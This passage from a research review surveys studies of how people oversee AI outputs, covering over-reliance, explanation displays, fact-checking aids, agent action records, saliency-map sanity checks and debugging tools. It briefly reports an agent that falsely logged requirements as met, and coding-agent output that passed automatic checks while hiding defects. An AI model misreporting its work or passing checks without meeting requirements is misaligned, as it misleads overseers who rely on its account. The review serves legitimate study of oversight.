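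Other interfaces add information. ReasonDiag, the system in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), highlights uncertain steps, shows how errors spread through the reasoning, and explains an error when the user clicks on it. If people found more mistakes with ReasonDiag than with ordinary text, much of the difference might be due to the software having already flagged them. A fairer baseline would print the same flags and explanations beside the text.

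## Timing and checking effort in tools for overseeing AI

A tool can present the same output from a method at different times and in forms that take more or less effort to check. It might show its explanation together with the AI's answer, or only after the reviewer has answered alone. It might draw a route on a map or list the turns in words. Timing matters in software development too. Engineers at Facebook fixed far more bugs when they received the reports while still working on the code.

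### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reviewers over-rely on an AI when they accept its wrong answers, and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and reviewers check the answers with one of two displays.

| AI's answer | Number | Accepted with display A | Accepted with display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 76 | 64 |
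| Wrong | 20 | 16 | 4 |

With display A, over-reliance is 80% (16/20) and under-reliance is 5% (4/80). With display B, both are 20% (4/20 and 16/80). Yet final accuracy is the same, at 80 correct decisions. Display A leads to 76 correct acceptances and 4 correct rejections, and display B leads to 64 and 16. A study that reported only accuracy would miss this large difference in how people used the AI.

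People would have given some of the wrong answers without the AI. If unassisted reviewers get 8 of the 20 difficult questions wrong, the AI caused only 8 of the 16 errors with display A. Some studies therefore count only the extra errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit, counts cases where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation but unassisted reviewers got the answer right. There were few such cases for each legal requirement, and reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes.

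### Making people think first

An earlier experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested whether delaying or withholding an explanation makes people use it more carefully. The analysis covers 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

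Two versions showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence score when the AI was uncertain. Three others were "cognitive forcing" designs, in which participants had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. Another condition offered no AI help. Each participant used two of the designs. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to remove and their ratings from 1 to 5.

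| | No AI | Shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing people to think first reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points but did not improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions the AI got right, which nearly cancelled the gain on questions it got wrong.

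People were only somewhat less satisfied with the forcing designs. They found them significantly more complex than the immediate designs, but the differences in trust and preference could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off, partly because people who trusted or liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation may reflect differences between people as well as between designs.

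The forcing designs used the same explanation, but people who had to click for it might never have seen it, and those who had to wait had extra time. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show which works best, but it found that many people overlooked information on the screen. The AI made mistakes when it failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and the explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized. Anyone who noticed that the bread was missing from the list, for example, had good reason to reject the suggestion.

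### Making an explanation easier to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tried to make checking easier instead of forcing people to do it. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In five studies with 731 online participants, people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was the AI's path to its chosen exit. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could find the error.

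| What varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or no explanation | 340 | Less over-reliance with the path in large mazes, but no clear difference in small or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or the same path in words | 340 | Less over-reliance with highlighting in medium and large mazes |
| How clearly the display marked errors | 286 | No over-reliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
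| Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| Difficulty of the maze and explanation | 76 | People put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes |

Some participants count in more than one row. The second row comes closest to comparing two displays of the same information, because a list such as "left, up, right" describes the same path as a highlighted line. The estimated difference was about 1.6, apparently in log-odds, which would make the odds of accepting a wrong answer about five times as high with the written path as with the highlighted one. The written path also did no better than no explanation, so researchers who had tested only that version would have concluded that showing the path was useless.

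Vasconcelos and colleagues reused the highlighting group from their first study and recruited the written group afterwards, which weakens the comparison. The difference is still several times the drop of 0.46 between Collaris and colleagues' two groups of bar-chart readers.

The blue path was different because it added information by telling people exactly where the AI had gone wrong. A real tool that could do this reliably could usually correct the answer itself. The result of zero is also imprecise because only 15 people saw this version.

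Making explanations easier to check did not have the drawback of the forcing designs, since people valued the easier explanations more.

### Fact-checkers with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. The study's AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average unassisted rater. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better. The researchers wanted to know whether an assistant could still help people on sentences where they were more accurate than it was.

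The study compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each condition. The table shows accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences for three of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |

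Search results and quotations were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters who had them were 73.3% accurate, compared with a reported 69.3% without assistance (p = 0.023). The separate figures for right and wrong answers imply an unassisted average closer to 67%, so the gain may have been between four and six points. One p-value of this size among nine comparisons is modest evidence. A follow-up with 264 raters found a similar accuracy of 75.1%, but it had no unassisted group for comparison.

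These conditions differed mainly in the information they showed, since most left out parts of the same structured output. The debate version also changed the form by placing arguments for opposite verdicts together. The study therefore gives good reason to consider hiding the verdict, but it cannot show whether a better layout for the verdict would have worked.

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts together also had all the quotations available to the evidence-only group, so missing evidence cannot explain their additional mistakes. A reader who made the best possible use of the display (the rational benchmark) would have done at least as well with the extra material. These raters gave the verdicts too much weight or did not examine the quotations closely enough.

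The benefit also depended on who was using the tool. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the tool's full output, including verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, though weaker raters may also have been less likely to return.

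In a follow-up on a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On questions where the AI had low confidence, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second estimate is uncertain. Because people also received more information, we cannot tell from this experiment how much the side-by-side format contributed.

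### Records of an agent's actions

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as comparing prices across several websites. To check its answer, a reviewer may have to read a long record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system for supervising a web-browsing agent.

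In the first study, one task was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, but only three of the six participants noticed. The second study tested three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. But each summary came with different questions, so the checklist's questions may have been easier.

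The third study balanced the questions across two displays. One was close to the original record, and the other added the checklist, highlighted the relevant passages and screenshots, and linked them together. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. The published percentages and averages imply the counts below.

| | Original record | New display |
|---|---|---|
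| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Under-reliance | 8% | 0% |
| Over-reliance | 46% | 46% |
| Average time when an error was caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when an error was missed (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of errors with the new display as with the old one. They seem to have caught errors faster with the new display, though the 95% confidence interval for the time difference includes zero. They were also more confident when they missed an error, but the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

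The new display changed both the information shown and how it was presented. Links and highlighting made the record easier to navigate, and the list of assumptions pointed out choices that readers of the original had to work out for themselves. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

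*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) came closer to changing only how information was presented. The tool picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer, highlights the relevant parts, and opens each page as the agent left it, with the same search terms and filters. Fourteen people used it for four tasks and used ordinary source links for another four. In both conditions they could read the full record and visit the websites, so the main difference was how much work it took to find and restore the right page, though the tool also added some information by indicating which pages mattered.

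On tasks that people answered correctly, the average time fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and they reported less effort. Confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% with links (46 and 42 correct answers out of 56), a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 with links.

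Neither study had enough participants to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Both may also understate the benefit of easier checking. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a researcher asked participants for correct answers and watched them throughout, so they probably checked more than they would at work. At the end of a busy day, a reviewer might do a 20-second check but skip one that takes three minutes.

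### Missing attention or missing evidence

A better interface can fix a failing oversight tool only if the tool contains something that distinguishes the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If a checklist shows the same green tick whether the agent met a requirement or wrongly marked it as met, making the tick larger or moving it will not help. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the agent's account, such as the page showing the actual price.

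An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying attention and evidence independently. Some reviewers would get more time and a bonus for correct answers, and some would get the evidence that the original display lacked. The invented percentages below show what share of the AI's errors reviewers might catch, depending on what had limited their performance.

| Version | Only attention was missing | Only evidence was missing | Both were missing |
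|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| More time and a bonus | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Added evidence | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Both changes | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If extra time and money made no difference but the added evidence did, that would be the clearest sign of missing information. The evidence would need to be shown plainly, because a red warning would also attract attention. It would also help to show a placebo group an equally prominent item that had no bearing on the answer.

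Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. The larger bonus in the maze study gave people no new information about the mazes, so the drop in over-reliance must have come from greater effort. A better display could plausibly have helped those reviewers. By contrast, Xu and colleagues split questions into smaller parts, which raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not raise it on detecting deception. They suggest that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was deceiving anyone. If so, rearranging the parts would not have helped.

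*Counting the Bandages* (2026) directly varied how much evidence reviewers could look up, though the reviewers were AI instead of people. They caught none of the planted errors without lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote programs that passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect that broke a less obvious requirement. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix. They could read the requirements and the code, but often had to devise their own test to see the program fail.

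Some results suggest that attention was the problem. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. They also spent nearly twice as long on the defects they resolved as on those they didn't, although some of that time must have gone into the repair. Other results point to a lack of evidence or skill. Advanced programmers resolved 57% and beginners 17%. Dissanayake and colleagues report that some participants never ran a test that could reveal the defect, and that others misread the evidence they had.

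A further experiment could give half the participants an input on which the program fails, listed in the same format as several on which it works. If these participants found many more defects than the others, the original tool had lacked evidence. If they still accepted the code with the failing input on the screen, a clearer display or more training would be worth trying next.

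## Human tests of feature attribution and what their displays may have contributed

Studies of feature attribution also leave it unclear whether people overlooked useful evidence or had none to find. In several well-known experiments from 2018 to 2022, attributions helped people little or not at all. Poor displays could explain this, but so could attributions that were unfaithful, meaning that they misrepresented how the model worked, or irrelevant to the task. No display could have made such attributions helpful.

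To decide between these accounts, it helps to know what the comparison group saw, how the researchers displayed the explanation, whether they trained participants, and whether the information could have improved performance.

| Task | Comparison group saw | Form of the explanation | Training | Could the information help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the more accurate of two price models | Random bars | Bar charts | Annotated example | Hardly, when the models were about equally accurate |
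| Accept or reject an image label | Label and confidence score, or an unrelated heatmap | Heatmaps or photographs | Five practice questions with answers | Photographs more than heatmaps |
| Estimate apartment prices | Predictions alone, or no model | Visible weights | Ten practice apartments with prices | Yes, when the model was badly wrong |
| Find problems in income data | Plots with rearranged feature names (survey only) | Standard software plots | Written tutorial | Yes, for at least some problems |
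| Judge a classifier with a hidden fault | Predictions alone | Heatmaps, concept scores or training images | Warning about possible faults for one of two groups | Mainly on images that contain the misleading cue |

### Real bars and random bars

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 online workers to compare models that predict Airbnb prices. In each of ten trials, participants saw two models' predictions for one listing, the error of each prediction, and a bar chart of each model's most important features. They then chose the model they thought would be more accurate on new listings. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. They tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right answer.

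Some participants saw the weights of a linear model, either a ridge or a lasso regression. Others saw SHAP values for a less transparent model, and a placebo group saw bars of random length. All the charts had the same style. The models used either 19 numerical features or 27 features that included categories such as room type. The accuracy gap in the table is the difference between the two models' scores on the test listings.

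| Bars showed | Correct, 19 features | Accuracy gap | Correct, 27 features | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | – | 60.2% | – |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 0.01 | 46.7% | 0.14 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 0.01 | 54.3% | 0.15 |
| SHAP values | 52.6% | 0.20 | 69.5% | 0.36 |

Random bars should have led to about 50% correct answers, but people who saw them with the larger set of features scored 60%. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants chose the model with the smaller error on each listing. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten listings with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which matches the scores with random bars almost exactly. The 69.5% score with SHAP was 9 points higher than the score with random bars. Without that placebo, it would have looked like a gain of nearly 20 points over guessing.

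Even those 9 points may not be due to SHAP. The two models in a pair differed far more in the SHAP groups than in the others, and that alone may have made their charts easier to tell apart. With ridge or lasso weights and 19 features, the two models were almost equally accurate, so participants had practically no difference to find and a better chart could hardly have helped them.

The rival account fits less well for ridge weights with 27 features. The New York model was clearly better there, yet people did 13.5 points worse with the weights than with random bars. A merely uninformative chart should not have that effect. The weights may have been misleading, or people may have misread them. It is unclear which, because the experiment used only one type of chart. Collaris and colleagues' 2026 comparison of SHAP charts tested three designs but had no placebo.

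### Heatmaps and similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 people decide whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of objects and animals, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's label and confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap from an attribution method, either GradCAM or extremal perturbation. Others saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that the classifier treated as most similar to the image.

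Another group saw a placebo heatmap, made by a separate program that highlights the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Placebo heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

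About 67% of the labels were wrong, partly because the researchers included images altered to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right more often than any group was with dogs.

GradCAM users scored half a point higher than placebo users on ImageNet. With roughly 32 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points lower to 4 points higher. The placebo heatmap may itself have helped people. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest to match the original collection, people with only a confidence score were 4 points more accurate than the classifier alone. All three heatmap groups, including the placebo group, were about 6 to 8 points more accurate than the classifier. Some of the benefit of a heatmap may therefore come from drawing people's eyes to the main object, regardless of which parts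 of the image the classifier used.

The better explanation for the weak results here is that GradCAM's heatmaps lack the information people need to judge a label. They often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Even a clear display of which parts of the image influenced the classifier would not tell someone whether the bird is a lorikeet. Photographs of lorikeets can help people decide, if they are able to spot the differences. With dogs, the photographs often showed a nearly identical breed, and people who saw them accepted more wrong labels on the altered images.

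However, the experiment does not rule out that presentation affected the results. The photographs differed from the heatmaps in both content and form. The researchers had also dropped three methods, including SHAP, after a pilot study because their heatmaps looked too noisy to be useful. Clipping or smoothing the scores can change how noisy a heatmap looks, so the researchers may have excluded those methods because of how the scores were displayed.

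### Visible weights and a missed mistake

In the four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but every participant could see all eight for each apartment.

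Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they varied only how they presented the model, but participants who could see the weights also had more information than those who couldn't.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, although doing so would have made them more accurate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who saw the weights corrected this error less than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

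The weights could have alerted people to the model's error, because they showed that two extra bathrooms added $700,000 regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In a third experiment, people recorded their own estimates before learning about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it.

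The fourth experiment tested the idea more directly by showing half of its 800 participants a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model on two such apartments when there was no message, but made no significant difference on either apartment when there was one. Judging from the published test statistics, the evidence that the message reduced the harm is stronger for the first apartment, where the reduction was about 2.6 standard errors, than for the second, where it was only about 1.3.

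The message added little to what people could already see, so inattention explains the result much better than missing information does. Researchers who tested only the original screen would have concluded that showing a model's weights makes people worse at catching its mistakes.

### Data scientists and standard plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a written tutorial, a model of people's incomes, and one of two tools. Five used SHAP plots, and six used plots of a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had built six common problems into the task, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average. They still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

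For one problem, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. This made the predictions spike at 38, but only 4 of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and added that it made sense.

In a follow-up survey, 197 data scientists saw either the normal plots or plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features looked the most important. Those who saw the rearranged plots had less confidence in the model, so they did not ignore the content completely. But they found the explanations about as reasonable as the other group did, and were about as willing to deploy the model.

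Few participants could explain what the plots showed. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on the plot for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for the plot of overall importance. About half did not understand these axes at all and often thought the scores were the model's predictions. The axis labels read only "Score" or "Shap value", though the tutorial explained them.

The evidence of the spike at 38 was on the screen, so an unfaithful method cannot explain why most people missed it. Clearer labels or a warning might have helped, but Kaur and colleagues did not test alternative plots. Some participants also trusted the tools because they were popular, which better labels might not change. Users of the additive model read their plots more accurately than SHAP users did. However, the two groups worked with different models, methods and plots, and any of these could explain the advantage.

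### Does the explanation depend on the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that needs no human participants. It replaces a model's learned numbers with random ones and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation barely changes, it cannot be describing what the model learned.

Suppose a model scores a four-pixel picture by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a weight and adding the results. The picture shows a bright shape on a black background, with brightness values of 10, 8, 0 and 0. The learned weights are 3, −1, 2 and 4, and the random ones are −2, 2, −3 and 1.

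| Explanation | Learned weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 3, −1, 2, 4 | −2, 2, −3, 1 |
| Weight × brightness | 30, −8, 0, 0 | −20, 16, 0, 0 |
| Weight × brightness, without signs | 30, 8, 0, 0 | 20, 16, 0, 0 |
| Brightness alone | 10, 8, 0, 0 | 10, 8, 0, 0 |

The weights alone, called the gradient, show how much the score would change with each pixel. The gradient changes completely, so it passes the test. Brightness alone stays the same and fails. Multiplying the weights by brightness also passes, because both bright pixels switch between counting for and against the result. But if a designer coloured pixels by the size of their attribution scores and ignored their sign, the two heatmaps would look similar, each with two bright pixels and two black ones. A viewer might conclude that the explanation had hardly changed.

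Tests on real image classifiers gave similar results. Gradients and GradCAM passed, since their heatmaps changed when the researchers randomized parts of the network, but guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM hardly changed. For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the heatmap showed which scores were positive and which were negative. When it left out the signs, the outline of a bird remained visible even after the researchers had randomized several parts of the network. When it included them, the correlation between the original and new scores fell to zero almost immediately. A heatmap can therefore fail to show that an explanation depends on the model.

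*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the check's results depend on the images and the task. If each picture contains one main object, a trained and a random network may both produce heatmaps that highlight it. When the researchers used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the answer, guided backpropagation passed the check too.

Passing is also weak evidence that a method helps people. GradCAM passed, which is partly why Nguyen and colleagues used it, but their participants did about as well with a heatmap that ignored the classifier.

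### Finding a fault nobody mentioned

Auditors often do not know what fault they are looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on misleading cues, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to images from other classes made the model predict the cue's class more than 85% of the time.

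In one user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They saw heatmaps, scores for concepts, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible cues.

None of the explanations was effective for people who did not know about the cues. For those who did, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only from concept scores, and only when the cue was visible.

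Automatic comparisons of the explanations support the rival account for the uninformed group. On images without the cue, explanations of faulty models did not differ reliably from explanations of sound ones, so a better display would have shown little difference between them. Some attribution methods also highlighted cues that the model did not use, so a clear heatmap could have led people to reject a sound model.

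The results for the informed group are harder to explain in this way. In the automatic tests, attributions could detect visible cues when the researchers knew where to look, yet people who knew about the cues did not clearly benefit from heatmaps. A concept score can name the cue, whereas a heatmap user has to recognize it in a coloured area. A list of the highlighted objects might have helped. But each method had its own form of display, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of its display.

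The researchers advise computing heatmaps for images that contain the suspected cue. An auditor who does not suspect hospital tags cannot deliberately pick X-rays that have them, but software that showed a wide range of images would be more likely to include some. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

### Predicting the AI and making decisions

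The choice of test can also affect how useful a display appears. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two types of explanation for a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content exceeded a certain percentage. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

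In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. Predicting the answer is a *proxy task*, a convenient substitute for the work the tool is meant to support. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with both the AI's recommendations and its explanations.

| | Predicting the AI: photographs | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: photographs | Own decision: ingredients |
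|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI made an error | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people preferred explanations that showed photographs when they had to predict the AI's answers, but they trusted and preferred ingredient lists when they made their own decisions. They nevertheless caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs. Results from the prediction task had not indicated that photographs would help people overrule a mistaken AI. The researchers repeated both experiments and found the same main results.

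The prediction task may force people to study the explanation, whereas people making decisions can just accept the recommendation. The results of a smaller study are consistent with this. When 11 people thought aloud while making their own decisions, 8 preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction task. Interviews in which participants talk through a display may therefore make it seem more engaging than it would be in ordinary use.

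Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar gap. Seeing the weights of the two-feature model helped people predict its output but did not help them price apartments. Neither result means that proxy tasks are always misleading, but finding that people predict a model better with SHAP values is weak evidence that the values will improve their decisions.

The food experiment doesn't show what made the photographs useful, because they differed from the ingredient lists in content, form and the kind of reasoning they required. A version that named the similar meals instead of picturing them would have helped narrow this down.

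### Clear explanations and unsupported conclusions

People can also understand an explanation correctly and then read too much into it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people four explanations of models that predicted disease risk. The models were simple enough that the researchers could ensure every explanation was faithful.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation could confirm or refute one statement but not the other. For example, a chart of overall feature importance can show that glucose matters most to the model, but not whether a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's regression, except for the counterfactual.

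| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Recognized what it did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how two features affect the prediction | 85% | 24% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% | 20% |
| Counterfactual sentence | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a formula or tree | 50% | 27% |

Random guessing would produce unsupported conclusions 33% of the time, and most of these explanations led people to draw them more often. People who drew such conclusions were also more confident than those who recognized the limits.

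Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misinterpret. The bar chart and the map fit this pattern, but the model itself does not fit it well, because it was the hardest to understand and people still overinterpreted it almost as often as the map. Part of the pattern may arise because people who feel able to read a chart are more willing to choose "true" or "false", which can be correct only for the first kind of statement. Common sense could also contribute, because most people would expect a higher body mass index to raise the risk of diabetes whatever the chart showed.

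Unfaithful explanations cannot be the cause here, but the effects of the type of information and its format cannot be separated. The researchers kept each explanation in its usual format because a common format would have made some of them harder to understand. They could still have shown the same importance scores with and without a note saying that a long bar does not indicate whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. If the note reduced the mistakes without making people worse at reading the bars, designers could use it to prevent some overinterpretation.

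## What studies of software debuggers found

Software engineers faced a similar problem long before interpretability researchers did. A program of 100,000 lines is too long to read in full, so researchers have built tools that point programmers to the lines most likely to have caused a failure. As with a list of influential features, the programmer still has to work out what those lines mean. Debugging tools are easier to evaluate, though, because experimenters know where the bug is and can check whether a participant has fixed it.

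### Slicing and scoring

Program slicing starts from a wrong value and leaves out the code that could not have affected it. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) described it as a method that experienced programmers already use. For example, an online shop's program might add up a basket, subtract a discount for members and print gift receipts. If the total is wrong, the slice for the total contains the first two steps but not the receipts. A *static* slice keeps every line that might affect the value in some run, while a *dynamic* slice keeps only those that could have affected it in one particular run. Both can still be very long in a large program.

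Tarantula, which Jones, Harrold and Stasko introduced in 2002, compares tests instead. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result. A line is suspicious if the failing tests tend to run it and the passing tests don't:

*suspiciousness = F / (F + P)*

F is the share of failing tests that run the line, and P is the share of passing tests that run it. In the shop's program, members should get €10 off, but the discount line takes off 10% instead. The two discounts are equal when a basket totals exactly €100. Two of the ten tests fail, both for members whose baskets come to some other total.

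| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the basket | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 |
| Subtract the discount (faulty) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 8 | 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80 |
| Print a gift receipt | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1.00 |

Tarantula scores the faulty line higher than the line that every test runs. But it ranks the gift receipt line first, because the only test that runs that line fails for another reason. A programmer using the ranking has to recognize such false leads.

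### Early slicing tools and the Whyline

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) review the earlier studies of how programmers use debugging tools. Those studies had fewer than 100 participants in total. In one of them, Weiser and Lyle gave programmers an interactive slicing tool and found no benefit. A follow-up study, which differed from the first in three ways, was more successful.

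| | First study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 100 lines | 25 lines |
| Medium | Interactive tool | Paper printout |
| Technique | Slicing | Dicing |
| Result | No improvement | Some bugs found faster |

Dicing takes the slice for a wrong result and removes the lines that also contributed to a correct result. This leaves the programmer less to read, but it can remove the faulty line if that line sometimes gives a correct result, as the discount line does. The two studies don't show whether the improvement came from dicing, from the use of paper or from the shorter program.

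Another pair of experiments suggests that using shorter programs might be enough to reveal a difference between groups. Kusumoto and colleagues gave a slicing tool to three of six students and found no significant difference on programs of about 400 lines. When they repeated the experiment on programs of 25 to 52 lines, the groups differed significantly in how long they took to find some of the faults. But three people per group is very few, and the faults changed along with the programs.

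The Whyline, a later tool by Ko and Myers, lets users click on part of a running program and ask a question such as "why is this rectangle blue?" It shows the code responsible, and users can ask further questions about that code. In a study with 20 people and two real bugs in a program of 150,000 lines, participants using the Whyline finished twice as fast as those using a traditional debugger. The tool combines dynamic slicing with automatic reasoning, visualization and a carefully designed interface. The study did not include a third group given the same slices as a plain list, so it can't show how much of the gain came from slicing alone.

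### A deliberately plain list

Parnin and Orso wanted to separate the value of Tarantula's ranking from that of a more elaborate display, such as Tarantula's original one, which coloured the lines of the program. They therefore showed its scores as a list of lines, with the most suspicious first, and clicking on a line opened it in the code editor. But a list is also a form of presentation, and it takes lines out of their surroundings, whereas colouring leaves them in place. A poor result with the list might therefore not apply to the coloured version.

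In the main experiment, 24 graduate students had up to 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One made square blocks in Tetris rise instead of rotating. The other made NanoXML, a library for reading XML, reject a valid file. Half the students used the list for Tetris and ordinary debugging tools for NanoXML, and the other half did the opposite.

| Average time (minutes:seconds) | With the list | Without the list |
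|---|---|---|
| Tetris, whole group | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| Tetris, students who fixed both bugs | 8:51 | 14:28 |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |

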